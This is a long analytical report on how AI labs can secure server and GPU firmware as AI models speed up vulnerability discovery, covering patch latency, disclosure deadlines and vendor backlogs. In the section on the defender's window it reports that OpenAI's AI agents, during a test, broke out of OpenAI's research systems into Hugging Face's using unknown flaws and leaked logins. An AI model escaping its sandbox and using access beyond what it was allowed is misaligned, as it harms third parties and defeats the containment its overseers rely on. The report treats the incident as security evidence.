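When a lab tends to find or miss flaws together, it is more likely to remove all five separate routes. But the chance that the attack needing three flaws survives also rises, from 0.8% to 20% in the extreme case. A lab that relies on layers of defence should therefore worry about blind spots that affect every layer.

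The last row may be the most realistic for a well-prepared attacker. If models can easily find a flaw, somebody will probably report it and the vendor will fix it. So the flaws an attacker keeps for years are more likely to be ones that models miss. A lab that finds 80% of the flaws in a test could find a much smaller share of the ones an attacker holds.

Running several models helps only if they miss different flaws. Three models that each find 80% of the flaws, with independent misses, would together find 99.2%. The chance that the attacker keeps at least one of five flaws would fall from 67% to about 4%. If all three models miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 67%. The eight models in the runZero audit fell somewhere between these two cases.

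### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary head start over attackers, which it calls the defender's window. Defenders can give their agents direct access to their code. They can also use frontier models, while many attackers have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The head start may be short. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that various companies had released open-weight models whose hacking abilities were only a few months behind the frontier. If he is right, many of the flaws that only the best models can find today will be within almost anyone's reach in a few months. BUSBY's exploits lasted almost seven years on average, but a lab shouldn't expect its discoveries to stay secret for nearly that long.

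For closed firmware, the lab has only part of this advantage. Unless the vendor shares the source code, the lab works from the same binaries as an attacker, though perhaps with a stronger model.

A state attacker has other advantages. It may have stolen the source code or have a strong model of its own. It can search for years and combine minor flaws that are useless alone. It can also buy flaws it hasn't found itself. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, describes how China has turned the East Asian market for zero-days into a supply line for its military and intelligence services. But she also finds that exploiting zero-days is becoming harder and more expensive. An audit that leaves some flaws in place can still add to that expense, because the attacker has to replace any it was relying on that get fixed.

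OpenAI sells models for this work, so it has a commercial reason to tell companies to hurry. Its strongest evidence is an accident during a test of its own models, when a group of AI agents broke out of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brockman, the agents combined previously unknown flaws with leaked login details, and the incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated its models. The incident shows that models can carry out such an attack, but not how often criminals or states use them for one.

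### Attacks in 2026

So far, there is little sign that attackers favor flaws found with AI. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws, according to CyberScoop. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in all during that period, and its researcher Patrick Garrity called AI discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", as The Next Web reported.

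These numbers are better evidence of how defenders use AI than of how attackers do, because a researcher who reports a flaw may mention using AI, but an attacker won't. If a state had used a model to find some of the other exploited flaws, VulnCheck would probably not know. The count also ends in June, before the open-weight models that Brockman expected at the end of August. OpenAI predicted in an open letter from the same month, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months". VulnCheck's figures can't yet confirm or refute that.

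Mandiant's figures, cited in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), are more worrying because the first attack now comes, on average, seven days before the patch is released. Installing patches faster can't prevent such attacks, which strengthens the case for searching for flaws before anyone reports them.

But the figure doesn't mean that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch exists. An average time to exploitation includes only flaws that somebody exploits, and a few zero-days that attackers used for months could lower it a lot. Vendors also often write a patch because someone has noticed an attack, so the number partly reflects how quickly they respond. It doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI, either.

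The average also covers all victims, but a lab needs to know when attackers will target its own servers. Rescorla expected attackers to use their secret exploits on valuable targets first, and the weights of a frontier model are among the most valuable. A lab may therefore have less time than the average victim.

### Who else searches NVIDIA's code

NVIDIA's public list of people and organisations that have reported flaws in its products shows some of the competition. NVIDIA credits CVE-2025-33250 to a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent and to Tencent's Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine. The list also includes several other Tencent teams and researchers from Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei Cloud and Tsinghua University. Organisations from outside China include Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the defence company Lockheed Martin and NATO's Cyber Security Centre.

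The list shows that capable teams in several countries, at least one of them using an automated system, are searching for flaws in the products of NVIDIA, whose chips most AI labs use. The people on it helped NVIDIA fix those products, so it isn't evidence that any of them is an attacker. It also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret.

The list may also contain examples of rediscovery. For instance, NVIDIA credits CVE-2025-23312 to both Ruslan Semchenko and a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, but doesn't say whether they found the flaw separately or worked together. The list gives CVE numbers without naming the products, so it doesn't show how much of this work concerns GPU firmware.

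Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list, though they may still have reported flaws to NVIDIA. Many entries give only a person's name or an online alias, and some researchers report through an intermediary such as the Zero Day Initiative. A recently reported flaw might not be fixed yet. If NVIDIA's own engineers find flaws through Project Glasswing, the company could fix them without crediting Anthropic. Still, the labs' absence from the list is a reason not to assume that they are already finding many flaws in NVIDIA's products.

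### When a report reaches a government

A lab can also expose a flaw by reporting it. Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to tell its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about flaws within 48 hours of learning of them. If a lab reports a BMC flaw to a server maker covered by the rule, the ministry could have a description two days later, before any affected server is patched. Given the supply line that DeSombre Bernsen describes, a lab has reason to worry that the description could reach China's intelligence services.

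How much a state could learn from a report of a flaw depends on how hard the flaw is to find. If several public models can find it, a state that searches the same firmware probably will too, so the report reveals little. But if only the lab's unreleased model can find it, the report could reveal a flaw that the state would otherwise have missed for months or years.

If a lab doesn't report a flaw, the flaw stays in its own servers and everyone else's, so reporting is probably still the better choice for most flaws. But the lab should protect its own machines before it sends the report, because a vendor is very unlikely to release a firmware fix within 48 hours.

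## From a report to a fix running on the machines

Patch latency is the time from the discovery of a flaw to a fix running on the affected machines. For BMC firmware, it is usually months. A lab that finds a flaw in a supplier's firmware controls the first stage and, if it owns its servers, the last. Other companies control the four stages in between.

| Stage | Who controls it | What the lab's models can speed up |
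|---|---|---|
| Triage by the finder | The lab | Most of it, including reproducing the flaw and drafting the report |
| Confirmation | The vendor | Some of it, if the report comes with a working demonstration |
| Writing the fix | The vendor | A lot with the source code, little without it |
| Testing on each product | The vendor and the server maker | Little, because the tests need the hardware |
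| Release | The server maker | Almost nothing |
| Installation | Whoever runs the machines | Planning and checking, but not the downtime |

Triage can take a long time when a lab searches thousands of programs. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. In June 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic had sent 1,596 to maintainers. Garrity estimated that sending the rest would take about 2.4 years at the same pace. By November, Anthropic had reported 13% of its candidates, up from 7% in June. A lab that audits only the firmware of the few server models it uses would have a much shorter list, so triage needn't delay it for long.

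The operator has to find out which of its machines need the fix. When Cloudflare dealt with an earlier set of BMC flaws, it asked the server maker Quanta about its firmware and learned that only some versions were vulnerable. It then had to test the patch before deploying it across its servers.

### CoreWeave's report to Supermicro

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out servers for AI, has a red team that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The team and Hoang Bui, who also works at CoreWeave, found a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware, and Supermicro credits them in a June 2026 advisory. The advisory doesn't mention AI, so the case is evidence about how a supplier handles a customer's report, not about what AI models can find.

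The flaw is in the part of the BMC that sends email alerts. Someone with an administrator's login could put special characters in the email settings and make the BMC run commands of their choosing. Supermicro rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10. The rating is lower because an attacker needs an administrator's login, but an attacker who has one could take over the BMC permanently.

Supermicro's advisory lists 23 motherboards and a fixed firmware version for each. When the flaw became public, Supermicro had created the new firmware but was still "testing and validating affected products", according to the advisory. Supermicro told customers to check the release notes for each product.

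The advisory puts its list of boards under the number CVE-2025-12006, but CoreWeave's flaw is CVE-2026-3820. CVE-2025-12006 is a different Supermicro flaw, which Binarly found and Supermicro published in January, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026). The heading is probably a copying mistake, but an operator who looks up flaws by number could easily miss the list or apply it to the wrong flaw.

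Neither company has published the date of CoreWeave's report. The closest public date is March 9, 2026, when Supermicro reserved the flaw's CVE number, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Supermicro published the flaw 87 days later, on June 4. For Binarly's flaw, Supermicro reserved the number five days after receiving the report, so CoreWeave probably wrote to Supermicro in early March or slightly before.

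### From AMI's fix to known attacks

The fix for CVE-2024-54085, the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, had to pass through more companies. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login of MegaRAC, the BMC software AMI sells to server makers. The firmware security company Eclypsium found it in late 2024 while examining AMI's fix for a similar flaw from 2023. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the earlier fix had worked but a new way past the login had appeared. Eclypsium couldn't tell whether the fix or some other change had caused it.

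On November 28, 2024, AMI reserved a CVE number for a flaw, and it published the flaw on March 11, 2025, according to MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025). AMI released its fix the same day, 103 days after reserving the number. Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware, test it and publish an update.

Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) tracked when server vendors released AMI's fix. HPE released an update for the Cray XD670, a server used for AI, on March 20, nine days after AMI's fix. Lenovo appears to have taken until April 17, or 37 days. A lab with the affected Lenovo servers would therefore have waited 140 days from the day AMI reserved the flaw's CVE number, however quickly the lab triaged the flaw and installed the update.

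On June 25, CISA (2025) announced that it had evidence of attacks using the flaw. HPE's update had been available for 97 days by then and Lenovo's for 69. CISA didn't give the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't tell whether the victims had failed to install an update or had none to install. Eclypsium had warned that installing the fix requires taking the server out of service, and that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware. A lab that has updated all its servers can therefore reintroduce the flaw when it adds new ones.

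### When the fix doesn't work

Binarly's work on Supermicro firmware shows that a released patch may not resolve a flaw. An NVIDIA researcher had found several flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware, according to SecurityWeek, and Supermicro told customers about them in January 2025. One of them, CVE-2024-10237, let an attacker install doctored firmware on the BMC despite the signature check.

Supermicro's check on firmware updates used a table inside the firmware image to determine which parts the signature covered. An attacker could supply a false table and change part of the firmware without failing the check. Supermicro restricted what the table could contain, but Binarly found a way around the restrictions and reported it on May 29, 2025. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), Supermicro did not confirm the problem until July 21 and announced a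 new fix on September 17.

Binarly bypassed that fix too, but Supermicro responded faster this time. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), the company reported the bypass on October 16, Supermicro confirmed it eight days later, and the flaw became public as CVE-2025-12006 on January 17, 2026.

According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), the September version went wrong because Supermicro added new restrictions but removed the ones it had added after NVIDIA's report. In January, Supermicro made sure that the table its code read was the one the signature covered, and Ivanov concluded that this blocks the whole family of attacks. But he noted that Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, and that on one of the two boards he studied, an attacker who already had full control of the BMC's operating system could potentially bypass the new checks.

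Fixing what Binarly regards as a single issue took more than a year and three full release cycles. An operator who installed every update on its release day was still vulnerable for most of that time, and would have had good reason to think the issue was fixed.

A lab's models could be more useful for checking fixes than in most of the stages the vendor handles. Once a fix is out, a lab can give a model the old and new firmware and ask whether the original attack, or a variation on it, still works. This needs no source code or help from the vendor. Binarly did this kind of check by comparing firmware versions and building test images. If a lab checks each fix before closing its record of the flaw, it won't remove its other protections too early.

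### Disclosure deadlines

A finder can't make a vendor write a patch, but it can say in advance when it will publish the flaw. Most finders have used a 90-day deadline. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter ones.

Google's Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to produce a fix and then wait another 30 days for customers to install it. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the vendor has released a fix, and will shorten the deadline twice more by January 2028. Anthropic's changes to its disclosure policy apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

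By contrast, the policy OpenAI published in June 2025 for flaws it finds in other organisations' software left the disclosure timeline open by default.

| Policy | Deadline after the report | Further wait after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for reports made in 2026 | 90 days | About 45 days before full details |
| Anthropic, for reports made from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | About 30 days before full details |
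| Project Zero, now | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | None |
| OpenAI, June 2025 policy | No fixed deadline | No fixed wait |

Both companies said one reason was that someone else might find the same flaw. Anthropic no longer believes that others are unlikely to find a flaw within 90 days, which was the justification for keeping it secret that long. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds that Project Zero can't keep negotiating with vendors about each vulnerability, because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

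Anthropic's deadlines are more flexible than the table suggests. It can give a vendor that is making progress another 14 days, and it can change a deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex. In June, Garrity found ten flaws still unpublished past the 90-day mark. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws already past the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

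Anthropic's policy also covers closed software only where the company has authorisation to study it. If a lab with a similar policy decompiled a supplier's firmware without permission, the policy wouldn't cover when to publish, so the lab would have to decide that itself, preferably before it found anything.

### Whether deadlines suit firmware

The cases above give four intervals to test these deadlines against. Two of the intervals start when the vendor reserved a CVE number, because the date of the report isn't public.

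| Flaw | Start of the count | Days until the vendor's fix or advisory | Days public without a fix under a 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI's login bypass | Number reserved | 103 | About 73 |
| Supermicro's first failed fix | Report | 111 | 81 |
| Supermicro's second failed fix | Report | 93 | 63 |
| CoreWeave's flaw | Number reserved | 87 | About 57, or more |

The figures for AMI leave out the server makers' part of the work, and those for CoreWeave's flaw leave out whatever testing remained in June. Four cases from two vendors are a small sample, but all of them took close to 90 days. Under a 30-day deadline, all four flaws would have become public about two months or more before a fix.

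One explanation for the clustering is that vendors work to the deadline they get. Binarly gives vendors 90 days, and Supermicro announced its fixes 21 and 3 days after that limit. If vendors do work to the deadline, a shorter one could make them faster, which is what Project Zero intends. The other explanation is that testing dozens of boards takes about that long. The public dates don't show which is right, because they don't show how many days Supermicro's engineers spent working on the flaw. But confirming Binarly's May report took 53 days, compared with eight for the October one, which suggests that some of the time is spent waiting.

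The case for pressuring vendors is stronger. Customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and a vendor that faces no deadline can leave them unaware of it indefinitely. Project Zero also opposes giving vendors more time for less severe flaws, because severity affects how much damage an attack does, not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys accepted that vendors had a fair complaint about sudden change, but he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline".

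The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that they would have to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. Some warned that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". With firmware, a hurried fix may also be a bad one, and replacing it means another round of testing, release and downtime. Supermicro's fixes failed even though it took more than three months to produce the September one.

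Both policies leave some room for such cases. Project Zero may still give extra time for hardware flaws, as it did for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, but an ordinary mistake in a BMC's login page might not qualify. Anthropic says it will agree on a timeline with the vendor for software that is hard to deploy and for flaws that need a change to a technical standard. The BMC password weakness from 2013 would need such a change.

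A strict 30-day deadline looks wrong for most server firmware at present. Publishing after 30 days would give attackers the details before operators had a fix to install, and the lab that reported the flaw would be one of those operators. Everyone else should still hear something before three months have passed. In a trial, Google adds each report to its Reporting Transparency list within about a week, without technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the list as head of Project Zero, extended the trial to Big Sleep.

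An announcement like this lets operators restrict access to the affected product early. Attackers also learn which firmware to search, which matters more now that a model can do the searching. The warning is probably worth the risk for a BMC, because an operator can put it behind a locked-down network and keep using the server. It is harder to justify for a component that nobody can isolate, such as the firmware inside a GPU.

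### What EU law requires of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts, including servers and their firmware. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, told manufacturers that by then they should have a working disclosure policy and a way to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Manufacturers file these reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

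The 24 hours start when the manufacturer learns that attackers are using the flaw. A lab's report doesn't start them if there is no sign of an attack. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of CoreWeave's flaw, so the rule wouldn't have applied even if it had been in force in June. It would have applied to AMI's login bypass once AMI learned of the attacks, but by then the fix was more than three months old.

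So far, the Act speeds up warnings about attacks but does little for the stages between a lab's report and a fix. That should change on December 11, 2027, when most of its other duties begin. Manufacturers will then have to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates during a product's support period. The Act doesn't set a number of days, so a lab that wants a firm deadline will still have to put one in its purchase contract.

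### A patch starts a second race

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix, as Rescorla warned in 2004. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then work out what the change prevents. Security researchers call this patch diffing. It used to take enough skill and time to give operators a head start in installing the fix, so finders often kept the details secret for some weeks after its release.

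Models have shortened that head start. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and produced working exploits for more than half. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait for the same reason, arguing that the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy.

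Anthropic will keep waiting, but for about 30 days instead of 45. The two companies disagree about how much a written explanation helps an attacker once the patch is available. It probably doesn't help a skilled attacker with a good model much, but it saves other attackers work. It also matters more for firmware, where the patch is harder to read. Linux fixes are public changes to source code, often a few lines long. A firmware update is a complete binary image that may contain many unrelated changes, so an attacker has to decompile the old and new versions and find the changes that matter. Binarly's repeated success with Supermicro's images shows that outsiders can do this, but the Linux result doesn't show how fast a model could do it.

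The long chain of suppliers gives attackers an advantage. Google's Willis calls the time between a supplier's fix and the product maker's release the "upstream patch gap", CyberScoop reported. A server maker that releases a fix quickly protects its own customers but exposes those of its slower competitors. With AMI's login bypass, an attacker could have downloaded HPE's update on March 20, worked out the flaw and used it against Lenovo servers, whose owners had to wait another 28 days for a fix. The attacker wouldn't have needed the update, since Eclypsium had published details of the flaw roughly a week after AMI's release.

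A lab therefore needs to follow releases from companies it has never bought from. If another server maker fixes a BMC flaw in software that the lab's own supplier also uses, the lab should treat the flaw as known to attackers from that day. Models are well suited to this monitoring because they can read advisories and compare new images with the firmware on the lab's machines. The lab will then know when to start protecting itself in other ways, though it won't get a fix any sooner.

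### The cost of hurrying

Installing every patch immediately helps protect against attackers who can turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, but it has its own dangers. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage.

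One outage at one agency doesn't show how often hurried patching goes wrong, but labs have particular reason to be careful with firmware. A lab can undo a faulty update to a web service in minutes, but if a server's BMC update fails, someone may have to repair the server by hand. A training run can also span thousands of servers, so an update that breaks a small share of them can stop the whole run.

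Operators usually limit this risk by updating in steps. A lab that updates 1% of its servers on the first day, watches them for two days and then updates 10% a day would finish on the thirteenth day. Updating every server on the first day would save twelve days. That is short compared with the vendor's three months or so, but the servers still waiting are in more danger during those days because attackers now have the patch too. The lab can reduce the danger by trying the update first on a few servers of each hardware model that hold nothing valuable, then immediately updating the ones that hold model weights, and leaving the rest for last.

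## Does faster discovery only move the bottleneck to the vendor?

A vendor that takes three months to fix one flaw may take much longer if a lab uses models to find and report hundreds. If the vendor can fix only a set number each month, the extra reports just lengthen the queue. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* makes a similar argument about open-source software, warning that efforts to secure it solely by finding and reporting flaws, while ignoring whether projects can respond, "are likely to fail".

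### A queue with a fixed capacity

Suppose a vendor receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 40. The backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 360 after six months. If the vendor handles reports in the order they arrive, a new report then waits 360 / 40 = 9 months. With 40 reports a month there would be no backlog, so the extra discoveries cause the delay.

Now suppose ten of the 100 reports are critical and the vendor fixes those first. The backlog is still 360, but none of it is critical. The other reports wait longer than before, because only 30 of the month's 40 fixes are left for them, and clearing 360 reports at 30 a month takes 12 months.

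With this ranking, faster discovery helps even when the vendor's capacity stays the same. Suppose the vendor can fix 40 flaws a month and a tenth of the flaws reported to it are critical. If it receives 40 reports a month, it fixes four critical flaws and 36 lesser ones. If it receives 100, it still fixes 40 flaws, but ten of them are critical.

Ranking is no longer enough once the critical flaws alone exceed the vendor's capacity, which in this example happens above 400 reports a month. The vendor can also rank flaws wrongly. If it mistakes two of the ten critical flaws for ordinary ones, those two wait about 11 months.

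Sorting reports takes time too. If the vendor's engineers have 400 hours a month, a fix takes ten hours and sorting a report takes one, then 100 reports leave time for 30 fixes instead of 40, and 300 reports leave time for only ten. Extra reports therefore reduce the number of fixes, and above 200 reports a month the vendor can't fix every critical flaw.

A vendor may also rank a flaw differently from the lab. Supermicro gave CoreWeave's flaw a lower rating because using it requires an administrator's login, but the flaw is much more useful to an attacker who can already bypass the login. A lab that finds several flaws that work together should report them together and show the whole attack, or the vendor may give each one a low priority.

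### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

The largest public test of the bottleneck claim is Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. In an update on May 22, 2026, Anthropic gave these figures for flaws that the model had rated high or critical:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings that outside firms or Anthropic had assessed | 1,752 |
| Findings that proved valid | 1,587 |
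| Flaws reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Confirmed flaws still waiting for Anthropic to report them | 827 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

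Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Its reports were also adding work for already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic also wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This can be consistent with the 14% figure because the average presumably covers only patched flaws, and so leaves out those that take longest. Part of the queue was also at Anthropic, since the 827 unreported flaws had not yet reached any maintainer.

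Later counts cover flaws of every severity, so comparing them with the May counts requires a different baseline. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives the May figures for each stage. Anthropic updated its dashboard on November 2.

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
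| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. The total number of reports rose by about 650 a month, and the total number of patches by about 100. Maintainers also acknowledged a smaller share of the reports, which suggests that some are falling behind even on reading them.

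The 90-day window no longer explains much of the gap. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, about 60% of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. But many of the flaws may be minor. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 findings that nobody had checked, and the model rated only 175 of them high or critical.

Patrick Garrity gives a bleaker count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He reports that Anthropic's public ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, rising from 202 to 217, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws. But the ledger shows the status of only some findings, and the dashboard's total of 629 patches is almost three times as high.

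Garrity also points to the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670. He takes this as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore aren't evidence that others rediscovered the flaws. They do show that Anthropic gave some maintainers avoidable work, because many of the findings it had already reported turned out to be duplicates.

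### How curl handles the reports

The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, provides an example of ranking. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the project brought its October release forward by a few weeks after receiving one report of a significant flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious flaws.

That report probably came from Luna Tong of Anthropic, who had used the company's new OSS Scanner. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time, although an attack would be very hard to carry out. The curl team was already overloaded, but it fixed the flaw quickly because it could see that the report mattered.

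The next batch was less useful. OSS Scanner sends its findings to maintainers without human review, and in November it sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers concluded after several days of work:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
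| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg still considers the reports high-quality because 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but he complains that they are too long and too often call a bug a vulnerability.

Findings the scanner rates as serious are much more reliable. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), security testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version; 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. A lab could save a supplier a lot of sorting by sending the most serious findings first and the minor ones only on request.

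Anthropic has tried to limit the load on maintainers. It intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified serious reports, and maintainers can pause the reports. Unverified findings have no 90-day deadline. But the scanner also shifts the checking of findings from Anthropic to the maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings.

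curl has also changed its own process. Since October 26, it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws. A closed firmware vendor can't get help this way, because outsiders don't have its source code.

### Companies that fix their own code

Companies have fixed flaws much faster when they own the code they search. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Security, which lets business customers scan their code for vulnerabilities. In three weeks, customers fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their code, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the tool writes a patch for each finding it validates, and the customer decides whether to release it.

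Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. The businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. But Anthropic doesn't give the number or severity of the findings, so the 2,100 patches could cover only a small share of them. Some patches may also not have been installed yet, a problem OpenAI found when it fixed its own code.

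Other companies also produced more fixes. Anthropic's May update reports that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, had more than five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Firefox is open-source, so publishing the code doesn't slow down fixes. Mozilla pays engineers to work on the browser and decides when to release it. A company can also increase the number of flaws it fixes each month, at least for a while. If it does this by moving engineers from other projects, it may not be able to keep up the pace.

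### Why firmware lies between these cases

Like Mozilla, a firmware vendor has the source code and paid engineers. It also has customers who can switch vendors. But it has to test each update on real hardware, which for CoreWeave's flaw meant 23 Supermicro motherboards.

NVIDIA's GPU drivers show how this work multiplies. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The fixed versions listed in ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* span three product lines, Windows and Linux, and several driver branches, which are release series that NVIDIA maintains in parallel.

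NVIDIA's bulletin listed some wrong version numbers, which NVIDIA corrected after a query from a news site, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026). The 570 branch had reached end of life and got no fix, so its users had to move to another branch.

Supporting old products adds to the vendor's work. NVIDIA still releases security updates for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, the oldest of which date from 2014, and plans to continue through 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026). This helps customers with old hardware but gives NVIDIA more combinations to test.

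However, much of the work of testing depends on how many updates a vendor releases, not on how many fixes each one contains. Checking that a new firmware image starts and runs properly on 23 motherboards takes much the same work whether the image contains one fix or 50. If the vendor releases an update every three months, a finished fix waits about six weeks on average for the next release, however many other fixes are ready. Testing then delays every fix but doesn't limit their number, and finding more flaws needn't make the delay longer.

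Combining many fixes in one update can delay all of them. If one of 50 fixes fails its tests, the vendor has to hold back the other 49 or remove the faulty one and test again. A vendor with a critical fix may therefore do better to release it alone as quickly as possible and leave less serious fixes for the regular update.

### Using models to clear the queue

Vendors can also use AI models to write fixes, and Google's CodeMender is an early example. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses a debugger and other tools to find the cause of a flaw, then writes a patch and tests it. In one case, a crash report pointed to a memory error, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in a file. A patch at the point of the crash would have left that mistake in place.

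CodeMender then checks whether the patch fixes the cause and whether the program still works. Another model compares the old and new code for accidental changes. In October 2025, people still reviewed every patch before Google sent it to a project. CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, or about 12 a month. That is far fewer than the roughly 650 reports a month that Anthropic added in 2026, though models have improved a lot since October 2025.

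The earlier example shows what such tools could do for a vendor. This table is based on the assumptions that the vendor handles reports in order and that 39% of them are duplicates, the share Cloudflare removed from its own findings.

| What the vendor does | New flaws a month | Fixes a month | Backlog after six months | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 100 | 40 | 360 | 9 months |
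| Merges duplicates | 61 | 40 | 126 | About 3 months |
| Writes and tests fixes twice as fast | 100 | 80 | 120 | 1.5 months |
| Does both | 61 | 80 | None | No queue |
| Writes fixes twice as fast but can test only 40 | 100 | 40 | 360 | 9 months |

In this example, merging duplicates helps almost as much as doubling the number of engineers, and it needs no hardware. The last row applies if each fix needs its own test on a physical device, for instance because an engineer has to repeat the original attack by hand, and in that case writing patches faster doesn't help.

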